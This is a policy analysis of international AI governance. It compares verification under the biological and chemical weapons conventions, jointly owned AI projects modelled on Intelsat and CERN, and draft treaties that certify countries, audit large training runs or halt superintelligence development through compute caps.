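Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate covers "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of the draft report (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). These agreements are provisional until members adopt the whole text by consensus. Russia and Iran have raised objections, and the United States has questioned the words "legally-binding" in connection with verification. Governments also disagree over transfer controls, because some want easier access to biological technology and others want to keep the right to refuse exports (NTI, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*).

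The draft would create a body to review new science and another to support international cooperation. It would also set up a further working group to discuss possible verification arrangements. So even if members agree on the draft at the final session, due from 7 to 11 December, they would not get inspectors. Their next review conference is in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

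Nobody can properly test accusations of cheating. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States of violating the convention through more than 300 laboratories abroad, but offered no documentary evidence. In November 2022 the UN Security Council had rejected a Russian request for an inquiry into American and Ukrainian laboratories, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but not their development. In October 2026 Russia, China and 16 other states asked for a review of the 1990 rules for such investigations, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

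### Why one industry accepted inspectors, and where AI fits

Chemical weapons are easier to detect than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and making it requires particular ingredients and leaves residues in the soil. Bacteria multiply, so a state can keep a few vials and grow a large batch within days. Training a frontier model is closer to the chemical case, because it takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A finished model resembles a bacterial culture, since anyone with one copy can make more. Compute thresholds go out of date, whereas the amount of nerve agent an army needs has barely changed. The same paper reports that some researchers would revise AI thresholds every couple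 of months.

The chemical convention was easier to agree because the two superpowers saw limited military value in chemical weapons. Troops could protect themselves with masks and suits, and both countries had nuclear weapons. By 1990 Washington and Moscow had agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. In 1969 American officials had also seen little military value in biological weapons, but they wrongly assumed that Moscow agreed. AI is closest to biological weapons as Soviet leaders saw them, because many officials think it valuable enough to be worth cheating for. Analysts who doubt that a lead in AI would last would disagree. Governments might still accept strict rules for narrow AI abilities that they do not want anyone to have, such as helping amateurs to make a pathogen.

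Commercial secrecy was only part of the difference between the chemical and drug industries. Chemical manufacturers also had trade secrets, but they helped to shape the inspection rules and tested them in practice inspections. They had a financial incentive to cooperate because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined. The main American chemical trade association warned that its members could lose up to 600 million dollars a year in sales if the Senate refused to ratify. The draft biological protocol gave drug companies no comparable incentive. A drug company's most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe, which an inspector could remove on a swab. American drug companies therefore opposed routine visits, but they were willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions under managed access.

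AI developers are in much the same position as the drug companies, because a model's parameters are the product and a thief needs to copy them only once. But an inspector can count chips without seeing the parameters, so a data centre operator might accept visits that a model developer would refuse. Access to chips could also provide the kind of trade incentive that helped to persuade chemical firms.

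Great-power agreement probably mattered most. The Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections in principle in 1987, and in 1991 the United States gave up its plan to keep a small chemical stockpile until every capable state had joined. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention the following year. On biological weapons, Moscow refused inspections in 1972 and Washington refused them in 2001, and industry's objections mattered because the American government shared them. AI is closer to biological weapons in this respect, since neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. Such positions can change. After nearly two decades of talks on chemical weapons, the superpowers changed theirs in about four years, but they did so as the Cold War was ending, and the rivalry between the United States and China shows no comparable sign of ending.

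## Jointly owned projects, from Intelsat to a shared AI laboratory

Some researchers propose that states build the most advanced AI together instead of inspecting each other's laboratories, since partners in a joint laboratory would see its work from the inside and would have no reason to race a project they partly owned. The Acheson-Lilienthal report applied similar reasoning to uranium in 1946, but the plan it led to failed. Communications satellites are a more encouraging precedent, because states did pool a technology with strategic value.

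### Intelsat

In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own and run a worldwide satellite system. The United States could have built one alone. Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorised, raised 200 million dollars from investors and ordered the first satellite before the partners signed. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, explains why Washington shared the system anyway. Washington wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a system that served only rich countries, and it needed foreign governments to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them.

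Intelsat's members invested capital, paid for the service and received a return on their investment. Their votes depended on how much they were expected to use the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls, including those to Hawaii and Guam, also counted, which helped the United States start with just over 60 percent of the votes. Its share would shrink as new members joined, but the agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent.

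Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percent of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so the United States needed the support of at least one European government. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members still disagreed after 60 days. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not block them.

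The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not build a rival system and because Washington promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent however much the country used the system, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. American negotiators had expected to lose influence as their technical lead shrank, and had accepted this in return for control over the early decisions. A state that expects its lead to grow has much less reason to make such a trade. Forethought acknowledges that this could make the United States less willing to share control of AI.

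The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. It remained tiny, partly because most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic. The two systems could coexist because a second satellite network did not threaten anyone, whereas an AI laboratory outside a joint project could threaten the project's members if it produced stronger cyberweapons than theirs.

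Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade. Domestic satellites, regional systems and finally fibre-optic cables then took much of its business. Competition in rich countries forced prices down, and Intelsat's rules against price discrimination extended the cuts to poor countries, where prices would otherwise have been much higher. The end of the Cold War also reduced Washington's interest in using satellites to win over developing countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

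Forethought calls Intelsat proof that several states can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance, and the history supports this for allies. But the United States founded Intelsat largely to outdo the Soviet Union, and it kept the United Nations out of the negotiations partly because it feared that Moscow would stall them. Armed forces also built their own classified satellites, so the partners never had to share the most sensitive systems. That separation would be harder with AI, because civilian and military users can rely on the same model.

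### CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the other common model. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. States pooled their money because particle accelerators had become too expensive, first for universities and then for small countries. They decide on each new machine separately, so they commit in stages.

The cost of frontier AI has followed a similar path, but Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that AI differs seriously in its military value and the risk of theft. Publishing a dangerous model would give it to everyone. Rivalry between states has affected even CERN, which let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. CERN is a better model for joint research on safety, which partners could publish with less danger.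 Rendall and colleagues think such research might succeed even if other cooperation fails. It would also make whoever first deploys superintelligence more likely to know how to control it.

### Four designs for a shared AI project

Most proposals for joint projects concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work at least as well as people. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a single laboratory for the whole world. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the Intelsat model into a draft treaty. Belfield describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and their companies. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and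 colleagues argue that middle powers should build frontier models without the United States or China.

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership | Middle-power project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all states, perhaps led by the United States and China | The United States and eight allies, with others free to buy in | The United States, democratic allies and companies | States with AI talent and chips but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone |
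| Control | Members collectively | Votes follow investment, with 52 percent for the United States | Washington decides and consults its allies | Founders choose the rules |
| Security | One isolated site in a neutral country | Model files encrypted and split among the founders | Data centres in the United States, guarded by its security agencies | As little reliance as possible on foreign-owned computing |
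| Outsiders | No large training runs and no advanced chips | Benefits if they stop frontier training, no AI trade if they refuse | Rivals kept out, but possibly shown test results | Looser research partnerships |

Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly because a system might become dangerous during training, before anyone has tested it. Every country that joined MAGIC would order its cloud companies to block training runs above a limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP, which they would lower as training methods improved. A thousand H100 chips at full speed would reach the initial limit in under twelve days, so the ban would affect many companies far from the frontier. *Taking control*, a policy paper from the same month, also pairs MAGIC with a worldwide cap on compute, so that MAGIC's researchers would not have to race anyone.

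The laboratory's researchers would first try to match existing models with designs whose limits they could prove. They would move on to stronger systems only if that worked. Staff would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives and promise not to do similar work elsewhere afterwards. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that one secretive laboratory might find good ideas more slowly than many competing ones. They also see a conflict between open membership and secrecy, which they would ease by letting many states join the ban but few people take part in the most advanced research. They do not address whether governments would accept the scheme.

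The Intelsat-style project would hire one or more existing developers and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would deliberately speed up AI, which its author accepts because a project far ahead of its competitors would have room to stop when its systems became dangerous. Members would need permission for any outside training run above 10^27 FLOP. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The plan leaves Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The author presents the plan as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

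Belfield's closest model is the F-35 fighter, for which allies shared the costs with Washington and received access according to their contribution. That programme became notorious for delays and overspending. The AI partnership would buy the next generation of chips in advance, train a model, and expand if the first attempt went well. It would have first call on the best chips, and so would eventually absorb private projects without a formal ban. Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and an American government project on seven criteria. In Belfield's judgement, the partnership comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility.

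Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because the risk of espionage would be too high. Allies can leak secrets too. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was British. Belfield would still let China see some evidence about the partnership's training runs, and perhaps allow arms control inspections, to show that it was not planning a surprise attack. The United States already organises many of the likely partners through Pax Silica, but that group does not build models.

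### Whether middle powers could afford it

Abecassis and colleagues start from the premise that a country that uses American or Chinese models can lose access to them, while one that avoids them may fall behind. The first risk materialized seven months later, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two models. The blueprint estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Its figures for October 2025 are 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries together.

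The blueprint projects the cost of staying at the frontier from past trends.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run, billion dollars | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster, billion dollars | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

Abecassis and colleagues point to more than 20 billion euros in EU commitments and five planned "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each. That money would buy roughly one leading cluster in 2028. On the same trend, a leading cluster in 2029 would cost about 39 billion dollars, and a developer also has to pay for experiments, staff and failed runs. The projections may be too low, since the blueprint cites a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that training runs would cost 5 to 10 billion dollars by 2026.

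Abecassis and colleagues answer that the project does not need to match American spending. They cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came close to the frontier for less money. They want the project to concentrate on reliable systems for industries that need to trust their software. That focus makes a useful model more likely, but they do not show that the project could stay at the frontier, as its promise of independence requires.

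The blueprint also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this figure includes people who have already moved to American laboratories and would have to be persuaded to return. American companies also sell much of the hardware, so Washington could slow the project by refusing export licences. Belfield considers an allied project without the United States possible but clearly second-best, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China. Even so, the possibility of such a project could help allies bargain for a better place in an American-led one.

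### The race with those outside

A joint project ends competition only among its members. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project with several. A merger would relieve Western companies of the pressure to cut corners to beat each other. The gain might be modest, because regulation could also reduce that pressure, and competing companies have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

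The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could lengthen the Western lead and leave more time to slow down at the dangerous stage. But China might merge its own developers, try harder to steal Western models or blockade Taiwan. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at about seven months. If pooling added five months and a Chinese merger cancelled that gain, the lead would be the same as before, but both sides would be moving faster. Forethought's best guess in 2024 was that a single Western project would probably intensify the race with China.

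In the game of restraint and racing, merging allies into one player doesn't change the problem between the two players that remain. Of the four designs, only MAGIC could put the United States and China on the same side from the start. But each would still have to be sure that the other was not running a secret laboratory at home. Hausenloy and colleagues make the signatories responsible for verifying each other's enforcement of the ban. Joint ownership would therefore still need the inspections it was supposed to replace, although the inspectors' task would be simpler because any large training run outside the laboratory would be a violation.

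China could buy in under the Intelsat-style plan, but on terms that Beijing would probably refuse. It could not be a founder, so it would have no part in the founders' separate vote on major decisions. A state that kept training its own frontier models would lose all AI-related trade with members. Beijing already calls the chip controls an attempt to monopolise computing power, and under this plan that complaint would be accurate.

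### Who would control the project

A jointly owned project would make it harder for one government to misuse AI, but Finke warns that the project itself could become powerful compared with any single signatory. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) takes this concern furthest. It argues that if AGI quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the first project to build it might be able to disarm other armies and stop anyone else from catching up, which would in effect make it a world government. Whether this could happen depends on how fast and how long AI would keep improving itself, which nobody knows.

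Several competing projects provide some protection against such an outcome. Rival developers have the expertise to notice that a competitor has secretly trained its AI to obey one person, and a reason to expose it. Competition also puts strong AI in customers' hands, while a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself. A single project would also work more closely with one government. Mainly for these reasons, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with much uncertainty, that centralising development would probably do more harm than good. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

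Supporters of joint projects agree about the danger but compare them with a project run by the American government alone. Adding other governments reduces the danger, because they can resist if one of them turns authoritarian. *AGI and World Government* expects Washington to take over any private company that comes close to AGI, so it favours arranging shared control in advance. But if the alternative is several well-regulated companies, merging them removes rivals that would otherwise watch each other. The case for a joint project therefore depends heavily on whether governments would take over the leading companies anyway.

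Rules inside the project could also limit whoever runs it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes such rules for a project run by the US government. A board of technical experts would have legal power to refuse new training runs. Either engineers or managers could trigger an emergency pause, and staff who disagreed could state their case anonymously through a representative. A joint project could adopt the same rules, and a treaty would make them harder for one government to repeal. But the board could do little if the people who controlled the data centres ignored its decisions.

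In Belfield's partnership, the allies would have no formal right to decide anything, and the data centres would be on American soil under American guard. An ally could protest or withdraw its money, but it could not stop the United States from using a finished model. This weakens Belfield's argument that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack because Washington could hardly persuade its allies and companies to join one in secret.

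The Intelsat-style plan gives allies more physical control. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and no one could decrypt the model files unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Engineers have not yet shown that such a system could withstand a government that holds the machines. Under the plan, the files would be split only if that is technically feasible.

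### Votes and benefits

In the Intelsat-style plan, the United States would own 52 percent and the eight other founders would together own 15 percent. Other states, companies and individuals could buy 23 percent, and the remaining 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that had stopped frontier training. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the principles it must follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders.

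The founders' vote would be the main restraint on the United States. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78 percent, and would meet the two-thirds requirement alone. It would still need the support of five of the eight other founders, so those founders could block a major decision, but they could not pass one that Washington opposed. The draft treaty also lists enforcement of its own rules as a major decision, so the United States could veto any action against itself. If it broke the treaty, the allies' main protection would be the shutdown switches.

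*AGI and World Government* defends unequal votes. With one vote per country, about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States, which Washington would never accept. With one vote per person, a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Forethought therefore favours fixed voting shares. It also argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition of a hundred million people matters far more than extending the vote to all eight billion, because the first step multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million and the second by less than a hundred. But the people outside the coalition would still have no vote.

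Giving them a share of the profits is a partial answer. Half of the 10 percent would be divided equally among countries in good standing and half according to population. If every country outside the founding group qualified, India would receive about 1 percent of the profits, and the United States would receive more than 200 times as much per person. India would get its shares free, however, while the United States would have to pay. Countries in good standing would also get cheap access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Hausenloy and colleagues would begin with benefits that cost little to share, such as medical discoveries.

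Like Intelsat, the project would start under temporary rules, which members would have to replace within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's renegotiation reduced American control partly because Europe's bargaining position had improved. After AGI, the other members' position might be much weaker, because the United States might no longer need their money, researchers or chip factories. Allies who want more than a minority vote would do better to get it written into the first agreement, while Washington still depends on their chip industries.

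## Draft treaties for AI: certification, caps and a halt

Unlike a joint project, which would bring rivals into one laboratory, a treaty would leave the laboratories where they are and bind the states that host them. Researchers have drafted treaties that vary widely in strictness. One would certify countries whose regulators meet common standards, another would put the largest training runs under international audit, and a third would stop work towards superintelligence everywhere. No government has adopted any of them.

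### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the mildest design, an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries instead of companies. The idea comes mainly from aviation and shipping.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits each state's system for overseeing its own airlines and publishes the results. It leaves punishment to states with large markets. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have similar rules, so a country whose airlines want to serve the biggest markets must meet at least some of the standards. The International Maritime Organization audits states similarly, and ports can turn away or detain ships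 from a state that fails.

Trager and colleagues point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when ICAO was founded, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain part of the drop.

The IAIO would write minimum standards with national regulators, then judge whether each state had put them into law and could enforce them. The standards might require a licence for any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for companies that train models above a set amount of compute, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

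The organisation could make these trade bans a condition of certification. Punishing a cheat usually takes political will, and each state hopes another will bear the cost. If the bans were already in every member's law, punishment would follow unless states acted to stop it. But if a country with a large market left, others might follow and the system could collapse.

The penalty works in aviation because few countries can do without the American market. It would be weaker against the United States or China, since other countries would have to give up some of the best AI to punish them.

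A rival's main reason to join is that it would keep access to foreign markets without admitting foreign inspectors to its laboratories. National regulators would inspect the leading companies, and the IAIO would inspect companies directly only for states that asked it to, such as poorer ones that lack the staff to do it themselves. Some secrets could still leak through the writing of standards. If a company found a training method that needed a tenth of the compute, the IAIO would need to know about it to lower its threshold, but the company's government would want to keep the method secret. Trager and colleagues suggest briefing the IAIO's head privately, as the IAEA does with intelligence, but expect states to withhold some information anyway.

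The proposal leaves open whether the International AI Organization (IAIO) should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership with companies, because the permanent members of the Security Council disagree more about AI than about aviation. Its board could reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries. The IAIO would not cover AI built under the direct authority of a state for military or intelligence purposes.

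### A treaty with conditions

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty in which states would agree now on duties that apply only to models above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine these models and their developers' information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

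A pause triggered by auditors' findings is easier for a rival to accept than an immediate halt, because a government that doubts the danger can expect the pause never to come. If the findings did trigger a pause, that government would have a strong incentive to dispute them.

The threshold determines how conditional the treaty is. Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals for international agreements would start regulating models at between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. By comparison, the EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models pose systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports above 10^26. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 in 2025, so under any of the proposed treaty thresholds the audits would start immediately for the leading developers, and only the pause would remain conditional.

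The pause would depend on tests that are still immature. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher cited in the review, argues that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that could persuade a government, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can do more with the model than without it. Others would make developers prove that their models are safe, as in other high-risk industries, although they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Test results will often be unclear, and an unclear result would let training continue if auditors have to prove danger but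 stop it if developers have to prove safety.

Rivalry also complicates auditing. Testers need security clearance to examine a model's inner workings, so each institute may be able to do so only for models built in its own country. Beijing would then have to trust an American institute's verdict on American models. In early 2025 China had no official safety institute, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work. A compute threshold can cover military training runs as easily as civilian ones, but a defence ministry would be especially reluctant to stop work on the orders of foreign auditors.

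### The 2025 draft to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system safe and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, which might last decades. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, so most put it lower.

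The draft has fifteen articles. Article IV limits training by the amount of compute.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| More than 10^22 and up to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and approved techniques only |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

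The treaty's technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as training for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The compute limits are low compared with recent training runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold.

Article V covers any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Within 120 days each member would have to move all such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them, updated at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, so cheating with only a small cluster would be slow.

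Under Article VI, monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and factories they could not monitor would stop making AI chips. Sales of chips to non-members would normally be refused. Transfers of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. Article VII would require continuous checks on how the chips are used, which might include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of electricity use and rerunning a sample of the declared work. If the checks were not good enough, operators would have to switch the chips off.

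Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers better chip designs, advances in making AI chips, and methods for training outside monitored facilities. The technical body would classify this research as either prohibited or allowed under monitoring. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Article IX requires each state to punish violations. It also suggests that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

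An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The body's head could change a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Taiwan, whose factories make most AI chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for nuclear safeguards.

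Under Article X, members could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, gives no member such a veto. The two powers would therefore depend on their own intelligence, the monitors at declared sites, and whistleblowers, whom members would have to protect.

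Article XI lets the Council respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, taking away AI hardware or calling for sanctions. Article XII goes further, letting any member take "Protective Actions" as a last resort if there is credible evidence that anyone, member or not, is building superintelligence in breach of the rules. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The member taking them would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat ended, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review each action afterwards, again by consensus.

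The threat of a strike on its data centres might deter a small state. The threat is hard to believe between nuclear powers, because neither could count on the other to accept such a strike. Using force can also end inspectors' access, as it did in Iran.

The draft does not exempt military computing. Sensitive sites could rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, but the technical body would still have to confirm that no banned work was taking place there.

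China would gain an equal vote and an end to the American lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the costs of their plan. The United States would gain assurance that China was not continuing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, so they sketch a slower route. It starts with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then adds yearly confidential disclosures about each side's most powerful systems.

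| | International AI Organization | Conditional treaty | 2025 draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Put common standards into national law | Accept audits above a compute threshold | Train nothing above 10^24 FLOP, declare chips, restrict research |
| Who runs it | A new organisation, with national regulators inspecting companies | A network of national AI safety institutes | The United States and China, with a technical body |
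| Penalty | Loss of trade in AI goods and chips | A pause in development | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, force |
| Military AI | Excluded | Within reach of a compute threshold, but hard to audit | Included, with lighter checks at sensitive sites |
| Why a rival might join | Market access without foreign inspectors in its laboratories | No pause unless auditors find unacceptable risk | Assurance that nobody else is building superintelligence |

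### One training run under three treaties

Suppose an American company plans to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, probably less than a fifth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025. Its 10,000 H100 chips would need about 23 days at full speed.

Under the IAIO's standards, the company, the model and the data centre would each need an American licence. The company would tell the US regulator in advance what data, methods and hardware it planned to use, and it or outside testers would assess the risks. The regulator could check that the run took place on the declared chips. China would learn only whether the IAIO still certified the United States, and nothing about the run.

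The run would exceed every threshold for regulation in the earlier treaty proposals, so it would almost certainly trigger the audits under the conditional treaty. The American institute would probably do the most intrusive testing. If the results were acceptable, the company could finish the model. If not, the network could order a pause, and the US government would have to decide whether to enforce it against an American company.

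The 2025 draft would ban the run, which is 20 times the limit. The company's chips would pass 10^22 FLOP after 17 minutes and 10^24 after about 28 hours. The company could keep selling its existing models, and it could train one of them further with up to 10^23 FLOP, half a percent of the planned run. It could also apply to train a new model with, say, 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinese inspectors would then come to the site and check that its training code used only approved techniques, a kind of exposure that the IAIO avoids.

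If the US Defense Department ran the same project itself, the IAIO's rules would not cover the project, but the 2025 draft would still ban it.

### How a cap could be relaxed or ended

A cap that made sense when states agreed to it may later become unnecessary, or a state may want to leave while the danger remains. Finke examined how eight earlier arrangements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, ended or allowed members to leave. None defined the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled, and they mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

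Finke assumes a compute cap signed by China and the members of NATO, who cannot switch off each other's chips. The best condition for ending the cap would track the real danger, leave states some freedom, be easy to check and have worked before, in that order of importance. No option meets all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to check but is not tied to safety, and developers could spend the last year preparing to race. Waiting for a period without AI accidents would give anyone who wanted to keep the cap a reason to cause one. A council of experts could judge whether the risk had fallen, but governments might disagree with it and resent the loss of control.

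Technical tests are also difficult to specify. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke recommends a cap that lasts five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on these, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A state could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips, members would be free to respond by the time it had built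 somewhere to use them.

The 2025 draft has no end date. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable all its large chip clusters before leaving. Even then, the others could use force to stop it from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after years of success in making AI pursue intended goals, expert agreement on the methods and strong controls on misuse, among other possible conditions.

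The two plans also differ in what happens when governments disagree. Under the 2025 draft, the cap stays unless both Washington and Beijing agree to change it, so whichever benefits more from the cap can keep it in place. Under Finke's plan, disagreement can end the cap, so a state that wants to race only has to wait. The 2025 draft suits a government that fears superintelligence more than being locked into a bad deal, while Finke's plan suits one that fears the bad deal more. A known end date would also weaken restraint before the cap expired, because each side would expect the other to prepare for what came after.

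### Military AI and the excluded rivalry

Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their proposal, although it seems to be the reason for the rivalry. They agree that it may prove especially dangerous, and they want states to pursue arms control in parallel. They start with civilian AI because arms control is slow and companies build most of the leading models. In 2022 American companies invested about 47 billion dollars in AI, compared with about 3 billion from the US government. Trager and colleagues add that armed forces rely on civilian technology, so civilian standards would also make military systems safer, and that inspectors could learn skills on civilian sites that they will later need on military ones.

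This is a good answer to the danger of careless development, but it does little to stop states from using AI against each other, because a model that meets every civilian safety standard can still help an army. The exclusion would also let a government take over a company's project, declare its purpose sensitive and remove it from the rules. Washington would be most tempted to do so with the most powerful models.

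### Rich and poor states

Caps could also preserve the gap between rich and poor countries. American and Chinese companies would keep the models they trained before the cap, while a latecomer could not train its own. The 2025 draft would make this worse for countries that want a chip industry, because the two leading powers could each refuse them chipmaking equipment.

However, a cap would also stop the leaders from pulling further ahead, and latecomers could still use open-weight models released before it. The 2025 draft lets members own and use monitored chips, and charges its running costs only to members of the Executive Council. The IAIO would help poorer states build regulators or inspect companies for them, and it or a sister organisation would share safe AI technology. These benefits would give poorer countries access to AI, but not a say over its limits. The IAIO's board would include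 states without frontier developers, whereas under the 2025 draft most states could only recommend amendments.

### Whether compute will remain a good measure

Compute limits rely on the observed pattern that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^24 in a little over four years, and a treaty that banned it at first would then allow it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most language models, alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold.

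Developers can also improve a model after its main training, or let it use more compute when it answers. A cap on training does not limit the compute used for answering. The 2025 draft concentrates on training because its drafters judged in August 2025 that running existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence. Progress since then has put that judgement in doubt. If models can do advanced AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what people use them for, which would be far more intrusive than monitoring training.

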